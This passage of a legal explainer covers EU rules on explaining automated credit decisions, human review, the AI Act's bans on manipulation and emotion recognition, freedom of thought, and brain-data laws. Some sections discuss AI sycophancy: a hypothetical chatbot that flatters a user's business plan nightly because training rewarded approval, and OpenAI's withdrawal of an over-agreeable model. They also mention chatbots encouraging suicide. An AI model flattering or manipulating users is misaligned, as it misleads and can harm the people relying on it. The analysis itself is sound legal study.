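If the agency wrote only that it had calculated her score by a recognised statistical method, giving balanced weight to socio-demographic and financial data, it would not satisfy her right to an explanation. She could not tell which data the agency used or what counted against her, so she would not notice if the unpaid bill belonged to someone else with the same name.

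In a better letter, the agency tells her that she scored 43 and needed 50. It lists the three moves, the bill with its date and creditor, and the account. It explains that the moves lowered her score most, the bill also lowered it, and the account raised it. It adds that she would have passed with a score of 53 either without the bill or with only one move. This letter should satisfy the judgment. If the bill is not hers, she knows what to contest and that correcting the error would change the result.

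The agency could also include its formula, since this one is short enough to understand. If the model had several thousand weights, she would learn nothing from the formula, but the agency could still identify the data that mattered most and test changes to them. The letter would have to describe that model, not a simpler one that is easier to explain.

### What happens to trade secrets

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if access would reveal a trade secret. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR rules this out, because the competing interests must be weighed case by case and a member state may not fix the result in advance. A company that claims secrecy must show the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies if the information contains other people's data, as the expert's list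 of scores would.

The person may receive only partial disclosure, but secrecy cannot normally justify telling them nothing. The consumer law blog post *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that consumers still have no direct right to learn the weights, but it sees the ruling as a first step because agencies must now at least show the weights to an authority that can order disclosure.

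### A reviewer who nearly always agrees

A company can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the decision, but the EU's data protection authorities said in 2018 guidelines that a token review is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome and must consider all the relevant data. The Court also used these guidelines in the Vienna case.

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied a similar standard to Uber, which had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not convinced that their involvement was more than symbolic.

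If a bank employee reviews 200 recommended refusals a day and confirms 198 of them, the employee may be rubber-stamping them, or the software may be good. An audit could tell which. If only two of the 200 recommendations were wrong and the employee caught both, the review worked. If ten were wrong, because they relied on outdated entries or the debts of people with the same name, the employee missed at least eight. The bank could also add test cases with known errors and count how many the employee finds.

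Working conditions also affect whether an employee can properly review a decision. An employee who handles 200 cases in an eight-hour day has 2.4 minutes for each, which is enough to compare a date of birth with the one on a debt record, but not to call the applicant. An employee who sees only the score and a red light has nothing to review, however much time the bank allows. And if managers demand a written justification for every disagreement with the system but none for agreement, few employees will disagree often.

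If the employee's review is a formality, the bank itself is making solely automated decisions. If the review is genuine, the bank may fall outside Article 22, but the agency that supplied the score may still be covered. Under the SCHUFA test, that depends on how strongly the bank draws on the score, and even a conscientious employee can let the score determine the outcome in most cases. Companies that want to rely on human involvement therefore need evidence of how people use the output, which is easier to collect if the system records what the reviewer saw and changed.

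### Can explanations mislead or invite gaming?

A counterfactual can be true but misleading if it leaves out other important factors. In the invented case, the agency could tell the applicant only that she would have passed without the unpaid bill. She would not learn that her moves cost her 15 points, compared with 10 for the bill, so she could not object that frequent moves are a poor guide to whether someone pays. The judgment gives her some protection, because she must be able to understand which of her data the agency used. But the Court also said that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to explain how different data would have changed the result, so a company may try to give only one convenient example. Courts can prevent this by requiring companies to disclose all the main factors.

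A counterfactual explanation also describes how the model worked at the time of the original decision. An applicant who pays the bill and reapplies may still be rejected if the agency has since changed its model, so the agency should make clear that its letter does not guarantee approval.

Like the Dutch government with SyRI, companies worry more about people gaming the system. The scoring rule in the example has four unknown numbers, the starting value and three weights. Four customers with suitably different records could work out all four by comparing their letters. They might then delay registering a new address to keep their points.

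The risk of gaming depends on the factor disclosed. Applicants can't fake a nine-year-old bank account, and lenders benefit if people respond by paying their bills. Indirect signs of creditworthiness that are easy to fake carry more risk, but applicants also have the most reason to question them. Complex models are harder to reconstruct than a four-number rule, and if a company can show that disclosure would expose a trade secret, the authority or court can limit the disclosure. The risk of gaming therefore justifies withholding some details but not the reasons for a refusal. Fraud detection is a harder case, because a fraudster who learns which transaction raised the alarm can avoid similar transactions next time.

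Even an honest and complete explanation may not change the decision. CK had a right to understand and contest the refusal, but the GDPR does not oblige a phone company to accept her as a customer. The right helps most when the data are wrong or a factor behind the decision is indefensible. Someone assessed accurately under a lawful rule gains little beyond knowing what to change.

### The AI Act and other new rights

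Article 86 of the AI Act covers some decisions that Article 22 misses, because it applies even when a human reviews the software's output before deciding. It covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those for credit scoring, recruitment and access to public benefits. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The organisation that uses the system must provide this explanation, whereas under the SCHUFA ruling the duty can fall on the firm that calculates the score.

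Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to an explanation, and CDBF expects that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could help courts interpret it. The article's practical value is limited for now because the EU has postponed most duties for high-risk systems. The amendment that postponed them also set new dates for Article 26(11), according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation. Article 26(11) requires organisations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists decisions about them, and people who do not know this have little reason to ask for an explanation.

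For loans, the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 provides a similar right, which member states have had to apply since 20 November 2026. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can demand human intervention, an explanation and a review. Here too, the right applies even if a human was already involved.

### The proposals to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law that would change Article 22. The article currently gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, and the amended version would instead state when such decisions are allowed. EDRi (2026) and AK Europa objected to this move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The exceptions would remain, but a court that doubts whether one applies can more easily rule against a company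 if the starting point is a ban.

The Commission also wanted to loosen the exception for contracts. A phone operator could have an employee check an application for a ten-euro contract, so an automated refusal is arguably not "necessary". Under the proposal, the possibility of a human decision would no longer count against the company.

The member states, which negotiate in the Council, initially resisted. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text that appeared to drop the changes to the structure of Article 22. But the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from 21 May, took a middle course. Its recital 38 again described a right not to be subject to automated decisions, but also stated that the possibility of a human decision does not prevent an automated one. If several automated methods are equally effective, the company should choose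 the least intrusive. The necessity test would then compare automated methods with each other and no longer cover whether the company needed to automate the decision.

Changes to the right of access could matter as much, because people use it to obtain their explanation. The Commission wanted to treat requests as abusive if people made them for purposes other than protecting their data. This rule might have covered a customer who wants an explanation mainly to get a phone contract. The Council's May draft focused instead on abusive intent, such as offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. The outcome matters particularly to employees. Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights at work, and Turki, in *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026), cites a European Trade Union Institute study that predicts the Commission's proposal will weaken workers' data protection rights.

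The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against, as Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament is due to settle its position in February 2027. Its members have tabled many competing proposals, and the privacy organisation noyb analysed more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy for its *Ranking* of members. The two institutions can negotiate a final text only after Parliament has settled its position. Until that text takes effect, companies must comply with Article 22 as it stands.

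## Freedom of thought

Freedom of thought protects the way people make up their own minds, whereas rights to an explanation and to human review help them challenge decisions that others make about them. Lawyers call the inner sphere of thought and belief the *forum internum*, and the sphere where people express what they think the *forum externum*. Most human rights lawyers hold that a state may never interfere with the forum internum, even in an emergency. However, courts have hardly ever applied the right, so its limits are uncertain.

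### The texts and the three elements

Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (a 1966 United Nations treaty), Article 9 of the European Convention and Article 10 of the Charter all bind Germany, and they guarantee "freedom of thought, conscience and religion" in almost the same words. The Basic Law protects faith and conscience but does not mention thought. This omission is common in Europe. In *The right to freedom of thought under the European Convention*, Benziger (2024) finds that only 18 of the 46 Council of Europe states have constitutions that protect thought itself and not just its expression.

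None of the three texts defines a thought. Shaheed (2021), in *Interim report of the Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief*, the first UN report to examine the right in detail, found experts divided even on whether emotions and preferences count. There is more agreement on what the right forbids. CIGI's *Freedom of Thought* (2024), a report by a Canadian think tank, adopts three elements from the legal scholar Ben Vermeulen:

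- People need not reveal their thoughts.
- Nobody may manipulate their thoughts.
- Nobody may punish them for their thoughts alone.

A state would violate a civil servant's right not to reveal her thoughts if it forced her to say which party she privately supports, and her right not to be punished for her thoughts if it dismissed her for supporting it. In Shaheed's view, punishment violates the right even if the authorities guessed her thoughts wrongly.

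The second element is the hardest to define. Shaheed distinguishes three ways of altering someone's thoughts. Coercion uses force or threats. Modification directly changes the brain's chemistry or function, for example with a drug given without consent. Manipulation, like persuasion, works through a person's psychology, so the two are hard to tell apart.

Shaheed also considers a fourth element, a duty of the state to create conditions in which people can think freely. Some people he consulted feared that governments would use such a duty to justify controlling what citizens read and hear.

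### Why the protection is absolute

The textual argument starts from Article 18(3) of the Covenant and Article 9(2) of the Convention, which let states limit only the freedom to *manifest* a religion or belief. In *The right to freedom of thought*, O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) infer that states may not limit thoughts that people keep to themselves, and they describe this as the dominant view among scholars. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the Covenant, likewise states in *General comment No. 22* (1993) that Article 18 permits no "limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought. The same should hold under the Charter, because its Article 10 corresponds to a Convention right.

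The wording comes from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948. According to Yildirim-Vranckaert's *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity* (2024), Lebanon proposed an amendment that would have left out freedom of thought. The Soviet delegate protested that science deserved the same protection as religion. The French delegate, René Cassin, agreed and called freedom of thought the origin of all other rights. He argued that a state can attack it indirectly, by making people profess beliefs they do not hold. Benziger recounts that when the European Convention was drafted soon afterwards, Pierre-Henri Teitgen wanted to protect suspects from police methods that took away their control over their own minds.

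Another argument for freedom of thought is that a thought kept private harms nobody else, so the state has little reason to interfere with it. This argument supports the bans on extracting and punishing thoughts better than the ban on manipulating them, because an influence on one person's mind usually comes from another person's speech, which the law also protects.

### How little the courts have decided

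Benziger found only one case under the Convention that seems to determine what counts as a thought. In *Salonen v. Finland* (1997), the authorities refused to register the name two parents had chosen for their child. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened complaints for the court in Strasbourg, accepted that the parents' wish was a thought within the meaning of Article 9. It still dismissed the complaint, partly because the parents could still call the child by that name. In an earlier Swedish case, atheist parents argued that religious instruction at school would violate their daughter's freedom of thought, but the Commission examined only freedom of religion.

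The UN Human Rights Committee has been similarly reluctant. It has twice found a violation of freedom of expression and seen no need to consider freedom of thought. Shaheed mentions one possible exception, a 2003 decision against South Korea. Prisons there offered better treatment to political prisoners who renounced their views. One prisoner who refused spent 13 years in solitary confinement, and the committee found that the system violated Article 18.

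There is not yet a leading case on software either. *Protecting human rights in a world of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a background paper by the registry of the European Court of Human Rights, collects rulings on expression, fair trials and discrimination but has no section on Article 9. The omission is weak evidence, since the registry wrote the paper for a seminar on those three topics, but it fits what Benziger found.

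O'Callaghan and colleagues write that many lawyers regarded the right to freedom of thought as symbolic, because nobody can observe a thought or easily prove that someone interfered with it. They add that when a violation was visible, as with torture or forced confessions, victims could rely on better-established rights.

### Opinion, privacy and mental integrity

Freedom of opinion is the right closest to freedom of thought, and it is also absolute under Article 19(1) of the Covenant. According to one formula Shaheed quotes, thought is a process and opinion is its result. A voter who compares two candidates is thinking, and her conclusion that one is better is an opinion. The distinction could matter for an app that constantly interrupts its users, because the interruptions may disrupt their thinking without giving them any particular opinion.

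The right to privacy protects much of what freedom of thought protects but, unlike freedom of thought, the state may restrict it for good reasons. This difference matters if thinking can take place outside the head, a theory that the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers made famous and that O'Callaghan and colleagues explain. Under this theory, a notebook that does for its owner what memory does for other people is part of the owner's thinking. Some of those who advised Shaheed would also count search histories and the contents of smartphones as part of a person's thinking.

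On that view, the police could never read a murder suspect's search history, even with a warrant. Shaheed notes that this would complicate the justice system and that the right to privacy already gives such records qualified protection. The theory may be right about how people think, but that does not mean the law should protect every tool of thought absolutely.

Article 3(1) of the Charter protects the right to mental integrity. Someone who secretly drugs a guest and causes a panic attack harms the guest's mental integrity, even if the guest's beliefs don't change. Some scholars read the right more broadly, as protection against any significant interference with the mind without consent. When Shaheed reported, the courts had not yet said whether it goes that far. O'Callaghan and colleagues treat mental integrity as a qualified right.

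### The core area of private life

Germany's nearest counterpart to the forum internum is the core area of private life (*Kernbereich privater Lebensgestaltung*), which the Federal Constitutional Court derives from human dignity. In a 2004 ruling on the bugging of homes, the court held that people must be able to express feelings, reflections and highly personal experiences without fear that the state is listening. Courts may not weigh this protection against other interests, so even a murder investigation cannot justify an intrusion.

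Conversations about crimes that someone has committed or is planning fall outside the core, which makes its boundary contentious. In 1989 the judges split four to four over private notes a murder suspect had written about his inner conflicts before the killing. Half of them would have protected the notes because he had written them only for himself, while the others thought the notes too closely connected with the crime. Because of the tie, the court could not find a violation. In 2011 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, excluded a recording of a murder suspect talking to himself in a bugged car, because speech addressed to nobody is very close to thought.

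The Constitutional Court protects the core in two stages, which it set out in its 2008 judgment on secret computer searches. First, investigators must avoid collecting core data as far as they can. If they are listening to a home and the conversation turns intimate, they have to stop. Second, someone must filter out and delete any core data the investigators collected anyway, and nobody may use it, even as a lead.

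The protection possible at each stage depends on the technology. An officer listening to a conversation can switch off the microphone, but a program that copies a hard disk usually cannot detect a love letter before copying it. In a 2016 judgment on the Federal Criminal Police Office, the court therefore accepted weaker protection during collection from computers and relied more on the second stage, in which an independent body must examine the data before the investigators see it. The authority must also keep a record of what it deletes.

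Engineers can build this procedure into a system. Bugging equipment needs a way to interrupt recording. Copied files must be stored where investigators cannot open them until the independent reviewer releases them, and the deletion log must record each deletion without recording the file's contents. A tester can plant a fictional diary among the files and check whether an investigator can open it. Software cannot reliably decide which files are intimate, so a person makes that decision and the system controls what happens before and after it.

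The procedure does not prevent every intrusion, because the reviewer may have to read the love letter to recognise it. In practice, the ban on using core data is absolute, but the duty to avoid collecting it applies only as far as is feasible. Two judges dissented in 2004 because they thought the constitution should not allow the bugging of homes for criminal prosecution at all. The procedure also covers only what the state finds out, not software that changes what people think.

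### Inferring political views from browsing

Suppose an advertising company records that a woman reads about rent caps, visits a trade union's website and watches speeches by left-wing politicians. It concludes that she will vote for a left-wing party. According to a Strasbourg judgment that Shaheed cites, an intention to vote for a party can be a thought. But nobody compelled her to reveal that intention, and the company observed only what she read and watched, not her thoughts. If every such inference violated an absolute right, a bookseller would violate it by guessing a customer's politics from a purchase.

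Data protection law suits this case better. The GDPR treats data revealing political opinions as sensitive, and courts can examine why the company wanted the data. In 2019 the Spanish Constitutional Court struck down a provision that let political parties collect data on people's political opinions during campaigns. As CIGI notes, the court recognised that the constitutional freedom of ideology was relevant, but data protection was enough to decide the case.

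Freedom of thought matters more when someone uses the inference. An employer who buys the profile and rejects the woman because of it is penalising her for a presumed thought. People who fear being recorded may also become more cautious, as the census judgment predicted. *Think Again* (2025), a policy brief by the human rights office (ODIHR) of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), cites research showing that people avoided internet searches they thought might attract the government's attention after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance.

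### Personalised political messages

A political party could personalise its messages without exploiting a weakness, for example by writing to tenants about rents and to farmers about farm subsidies. It would be exploiting a weakness if it used online behaviour to identify people with severe anxiety and sent them frightening messages about crime late at night, without disclosing why they were chosen.

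Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence people's decisions covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. The late-night messages fit this definition, but the message to tenants does not. It may be impossible to prove whether the messages worked. Yildirim-Vranckaert gives an older example, an American campaign that sold cigarettes to women as "torches of freedom", and credits it with a rise in women's smoking from 5% to 33.3% between 1923 and 1965. Much else changed in those four decades, and the figures do not isolate the campaign's effect. A court that required proof that a party's messages had changed minds would face the same problem.

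### A flattering chatbot

A man asks a chatbot every evening about his plan to leave his job and start a business. The chatbot praises the plan each time because its training rewarded answers that users liked. After three months, he is certain the business will succeed. Nobody at the chatbot company wanted him to resign or targeted him because of a weakness.

Such flattery can arise by accident. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its model GPT-4o excessively agreeable, and said it had given too much weight to users' short-term feedback. A definition of manipulation that requires intent would miss this case, although the man's judgement may suffer more than that of a voter who sees one misleading advertisement.

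*Political Manipulation in the Age of Interactive AI* (Rinaldi, 2026) describes a similar problem with political conversations. Chatbots appear neutral but can gradually steer a person's reasoning over many exchanges. Companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners, add emotional attachment. ODIHR considers them especially risky for young people and people with mental health problems, points to cases in which chatbots encouraged suicide, and wants some uses banned. The case for intervening is strongest there, but it rests on the danger to life as much as on freedom of thought.

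### Brain data

Guido Girardi, a former Chilean senator, bought Insight, a headset from the US company Emotiv that measures electrical activity in the brain. Girardi had promoted a 2021 amendment to Chile's constitution that requires the law to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. His free licence did not let him export his own recordings, which Emotiv stored in its cloud. The company's terms let it keep anonymised data for research even after a customer closed their account.

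In *Girardi v. Emotiv*, decided on 9 August 2023, Chile's Supreme Court ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's brain data and told the authorities to examine the company's device. The court held that data collected for one purpose may not be used for another unless the person knows and agrees, and that research requires specific consent. It based its decision on the rights to privacy and to physical and mental integrity, and did not find a violation of freedom of thought. Under the ruling, developers need to obtain separate consent for research and provide a way to delete recordings, both of which are familiar requirements.

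The ruling also did not depend on whether the headset could read thoughts. O'Callaghan and colleagues warned in 2023 against exaggerating what such technology could do. In one widely cited study, researchers inferred suicidal thoughts from brain scans with 91% accuracy, but they compared only 17 people with such thoughts to 17 without them, and the method needed the participants' full cooperation. In 2025, ODIHR still did not think full thought-reading was possible, though it considered devices increasingly able to infer mental states. Even an inaccurate device can threaten the right if an interrogator or employer acts on its results.

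### The central difficulty

The right runs into trouble if one combines four claims that each look plausible:

1. Freedom of thought is absolute, so no reason can justify an interference.
2. Much ordinary speech changes people's minds without their consent.
3. If every such change is an interference, ordinary persuasion is unlawful.
4. If such changes are not interferences, the right forbids little beyond torture, threats and forced drugging, which other rights already forbid.

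The second claim is hard to deny. A sermon, a bad restaurant review or a friend's remark can change someone's mind before they can object. The third would produce absurd results. O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that one person's freedom of thought, as an absolute right, would always take precedence when it conflicted with another's freedom of expression. People might then say less for fear of influencing others. This would damage thought, which develops through conversation. The psychologist Lev Vygotsky argued that children first think aloud with adults and only later silently.

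The drafters of the Covenant avoided this result by stating that the ban on coercion did not cover moral or intellectual persuasion. CIGI likewise maintains that an absolute right does not make every influence a violation. The argument's weak point is therefore the fourth claim, which assumes that the only options are to forbid all persuasion or to forbid only the crudest methods. A threshold could separate lawful from unlawful influence.

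Critics may reply that a threshold merely hides the weighing of interests, since judges would consider the same interests in deciding whether an interference had occurred as they would in deciding whether it was justified. The ban on torture and inhuman treatment suggests that this is tolerable. That ban is also absolute, yet the Strasbourg court applies it only to treatment that reaches a minimum severity, which depends on factors such as its duration and the victim's age and health. No public benefit can excuse treatment that severe. However, judges have decades of torture cases to guide them and almost no cases on manipulation.

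Courts also have good reason to set a high threshold for finding interference with freedom of thought, because a mistaken finding would have severe consequences. *Upgrading the protection of children from manipulative and addictive strategies* (2022), a paper on online games, argues that a game which interferes with children's freedom of thought is unlawful however well it complies with data protection rules. On this view, parental consent forms, short storage periods and a legitimate business interest would not make it lawful.

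### Proposed thresholds

Shaheed suggests judging an influence case by case on four factors: whether the person gave free and informed consent, whether a reasonable person would have noticed the influence, whether the influencer exploited greater power, and whether there was harm. Commentators disagree about whether harm is necessary. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) holds that manipulation becomes a legal wrong only if someone proves harm, and observes that parents may lawfully trick children into eating vegetables. Other commentators, whom Shaheed consulted, think harm makes a violation worse but is not required for one, since an influence can undermine someone's reasoning even when the outcome is good.

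Keese and Leiser (2025) propose a more structured test in *Online Manipulation as a Potential Interference*. In their view, manipulation interferes with freedom of thought once it affects a person's mental autonomy "in a sufficiently global manner". They ask four questions to decide this, and the table applies those questions to the late-night messages and the flattering chatbot.

| Question | Messages to anxious voters | Flattering chatbot |
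| --- | --- | --- |
| Was the influence or its source hidden? | Yes, recipients do not know why the party chose them | Partly, the user knows it is a chatbot but not that training rewarded flattery |
| Was the person vulnerable, or the other side better informed or more powerful? | Yes, the party selected people for their anxiety | The company knows far more about the system, and some users are vulnerable |
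| Did it target a serious and important thought, or mental processes linked to core aspects of autonomy? | Yes, a decision about how to vote | Sometimes, for example a decision to leave a job, but not the choice of a recipe |
| How often and for how long? | Perhaps a few times | Every evening for months |

The test covers attempted influence, so nobody has to prove that a voter changed her mind. It also applies to people outside the usual vulnerable groups, because an imbalance of information or power is enough. This answers a criticism by Yildirim-Vranckaert, who argues that anyone can become a target once a company has profiled them in detail. But the four questions leave unclear how much repetition makes up for weak concealment, so the chatbot remains a doubtful case.

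The third question is controversial. Its standard of "cogency, seriousness, cohesion and importance" comes from the Strasbourg court's case law on beliefs. Benziger finds it unthinkable to apply this standard to thoughts, because the right exists to keep a person's inner life free from outside judgement. The objection is convincing for the other two elements of the right, since a state should not punish even a trivial thought. But manipulation requires some filter, because otherwise any toothpaste advertisement that uses a hidden psychological trick could violate an absolute right.

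Rinaldi reads Articles 9 and 10 of the Convention together. Article 9 would protect the process of forming beliefs and political judgements as well as settled beliefs, and freedom of opinion under Article 10 would cover the move from private deliberation to expression. This reading would bring chatbots within the Convention and would apply to both the governments that regulate them and the companies behind them. Rinaldi identifies what the law should protect, but a court would still need a test of how much influence is too much.

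ODIHR adopts Shaheed's factors and also asks when an intrusion deserves absolute protection and when the qualified right to privacy is enough. It summarises criteria from the legal scholars Sjors Ligthart and Naomi van de Pol, including how severe the mental effects are, whether the method bypasses the person's control over their thoughts, how vulnerable the person is, and the context. The result would resemble German law, with a small absolute core inside a larger area where courts may weigh interests. This is the most promising solution, because an influence that falls outside the core can still be unlawful.

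### Which threshold a developer could apply

The bans on coercion and direct modification are the easiest to follow. A developer knows whether a headset stimulates the brain or only measures it, and can block stimulation until the user agrees. For manipulation, Keese and Leiser's test comes closest to one a developer could use before release. The developer can check whether an advertisement names its sponsor and explains why the recipient is seeing it. The developer can also inspect the targeting data and remove categories such as anxiety or recent bereavement. After release, the developer can measure how often and for how long people use the system.

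It is harder to program a system to recognise which topics are important. A team could list sensitive ones such as voting, religion and medical treatment, but a conversation about a recipe can turn into one about an eating disorder. Harm often appears only after a system is released. A ticked box records consent but does not prove that somebody understood how the system would influence them. A court would have to judge when an influence has become "sufficiently global", because this cannot be determined from logs.

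A developer who needs a firm rule today could combine the first two questions into a ban on using hidden methods to exploit a weakness that the system has detected in a person. This rule would stop the late-night messages but allow the openly labelled message to tenants. It would also let supermarkets put fruit at eye level, because they have not singled out any customer's weakness. It would not stop the flattering chatbot, which does not rely on detecting a weakness and might keep flattering the user even if a label warned them. To catch that, the developer would have to test the chatbot over months of conversation, and no court has yet decided how much flattery the right allows.

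## Legal bans on manipulation and emotion recognition

Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans some uses of AI outright. Point (a) covers manipulation and deception, point (b) the exploitation of vulnerable people, and point (f) the inference of emotions at work and in education. The bans apply to both suppliers and professional users of AI systems. Companies that breach them can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

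The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain each ban with examples and list freedom of thought among the rights underlying Article 5. The guidelines do not bind the courts. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly because violations interfere most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines.

### Manipulation and deception

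Article 5(1)(a) bans a system only if it uses a prohibited technique, the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour or is meant to, and the distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

The original proposal for the EU AI Act covered only subliminal techniques, and amendments from the European Parliament added manipulative and deceptive ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. A subliminal technique works below awareness, like an image flashed too briefly to notice. A manipulative technique undermines free choice, often by exploiting a cognitive bias, and can qualify even if the person notices the attempt but cannot resist it. A deceptive technique uses false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to run a scam.

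The ban can apply even when nobody intends the manipulation. The European Commission notes that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training text or from human feedback, which trains it to favour answers people rate highly. However, purely incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider took appropriate precautions against significant harm. A chatbot's accidental false statements are usually outside the ban too, if the company warned users, built in safeguards and did not offer the chatbot for sensitive uses such as health advice.

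Behaviour is materially distorted if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide differently. The Commission borrows this test from the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer protection law. Under that directive, an authority need only show that a practice is likely to affect the average consumer's decision. For AI, the authority would consider the average member of the targeted group, or a specific person if the system tailors its messages too closely for an average to be useful.

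The harm can be physical, psychological or financial. Its significance depends on how severe and lasting it is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Bruises are normally too minor. A well-being chatbot that pushes users into strenuous exercise without rest or water could fall under the ban, because a user might have a heart attack. By contrast, the Commission would allow a therapeutic chatbot to use subliminal techniques to help users stop smoking, since the benefit to their health outweighs the temporary discomfort. The users' loss of control over their own minds does not count as a harm in itself.

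The flattering chatbot from the discussion of freedom of thought could therefore break the law. It learned to flatter during training, and if the man resigns and loses his savings, the harm is financial. The company's best defence would be that it could not have foreseen this or had taken precautions. That defence has been harder to make since OpenAI publicly withdrew an overly agreeable model in 2025.

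The late-night messages to anxious voters are more likely to escape the ban. They may distort a voter's decision, but voting for another party does not harm the voter's health or finances. The guidelines mention harm to society mainly as something that can compound harm to individuals. The EU's 2024 regulation on political advertising is a better tool against such messages because it forbids targeting online political advertisements with profiles based on health data.

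### Exploiting vulnerable people

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It also requires material distortion and significant harm, but not an appreciable impairment of the ability to make an informed decision, because these people may already find it harder to recognise or resist exploitation.

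The European Commission gives the example of a toy that rewards children with virtual praise for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing on furniture. Another example is an algorithm that advertises predatory loans to people in poor postcodes who are in financial distress. The ban does not cover an advertiser who only selects customers by their brand of phone, even though the brand may indicate their income.

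Loneliness does not count as a specific social situation, because anyone can experience it. Of the two bans, only point (a) can therefore cover a companion chatbot that exploits an adult's loneliness. Keese and Leiser's test for freedom of thought is broader here, because an imbalance of information or power is enough.

### Emotion recognition at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) bans AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban applies whether or not the system causes harm. The legislature was concerned that employees and students can hardly refuse these systems and that the science behind them is doubtful. People express emotions differently across cultures and situations, so a system may mistake concentration for anger.

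The guidelines limit the ban to inferences from biometric data, meaning data about the body or physical behaviour, such as a person's face, voice or way of typing. Under the guidelines, emotions include intentions but not physical states such as pain or fatigue. The table gives the European Commission's examples.

| Setting | Banned | Outside the ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Call centre | Tracking employees' anger by voice | Tracking customers' anger by voice |
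| Television studio or shop | Concluding from a missing smile that an employee is unhappy | Counting how often a newsreader smiles |
| Online exam | Detecting a student's anxiety | Following eye movements to detect cheating |
| Language learning | An emotion-reading app that a school requires | The same app, used privately |
| Health and safety | Monitoring employees for burnout or general stress | Detecting a driver's fatigue |

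An employer may measure stress when that stress creates a specific danger, for example when someone operates hazardous machinery, but may not use the data to assess performance. The medical exception covers certified medical devices but not general well-being programmes. Outside work and education, emotion recognition is usually a high-risk use under the AI Act and carries its own duties.

### A new ban and the start of enforcement

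The European Commission must review the list of bans every year, but only the legislature can change it. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) sets two conditions for considering an addition: a new practice must undermine fundamental rights or EU values, and other EU law must not fully cover it. When the Commission consulted the member states in spring 2025, most saw no need for changes. One suggested banning AI that develops malware, but existing law seemed sufficient to the Commission.

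The legislature nevertheless added a ban on nudification, which has applied since 2 December 2026. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) quotes the new provisions, which prohibit AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent, or that generate child sexual abuse material. The victim does not have to prove that anyone's behaviour changed or that significant harm followed. Testers can check whether a system produces such images, but an image alone does not show whether the person consented.

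The older bans have applied since February 2025, but enforcement did not begin until 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), its AI Office supervises systems whose provider also supplies the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into very large platforms and search engines. National authorities supervise most others. So the AI Office would investigate manipulation by ChatGPT, while a national authority would normally deal with a shop that bought cameras to read its cashiers' moods.

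No fine under Article 5 was publicly known by early December 2026. Some authorities were not ready. In August, B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) reported that Denmark had not yet designated its national supervisor. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) notes that researchers expect enforcement to be uneven under such a decentralised system.

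### Deceptive interfaces and brain data

Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, a 2022 EU law on online services, forbids online platforms to design or operate their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users or otherwise materially impairs their ability to decide freely. It is stricter than the AI Act in that a violation does not require harm. A platform might break it by making an account much harder to close than to open. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros under the Digital Services Act, partly because its blue checkmark misled users. Anyone could buy the mark, and X did not meaningfully verify who was behind the account.

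Article 25, however, does not apply to practices already covered by the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive or the GDPR, and it binds only online platforms, which publish content for their users. The EU has classified ChatGPT as a search engine. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that the classification covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information, not the part that talks. Article 25 therefore does not govern what the chatbot tells a user in conversation.

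Brain-data laws mostly regulate what companies may learn from the nervous system. Chile protected brain activity in its constitution, and its Supreme Court relied on that protection in *Girardi v. Emotiv*. In the United States, Colorado and California extended their privacy laws to neural data in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. The definitions differ in ways that matter to developers:

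- Colorado requires consent for the use of neural data, but covers such data only if a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone.
- California has no such condition, but gives consumers a right to limit the use of the data instead of requiring consent beforehand. It excludes anything inferred from non-neural information.
- Connecticut covers only the central nervous system, so a wristband that reads nerve signals in the arm may fall outside its law.

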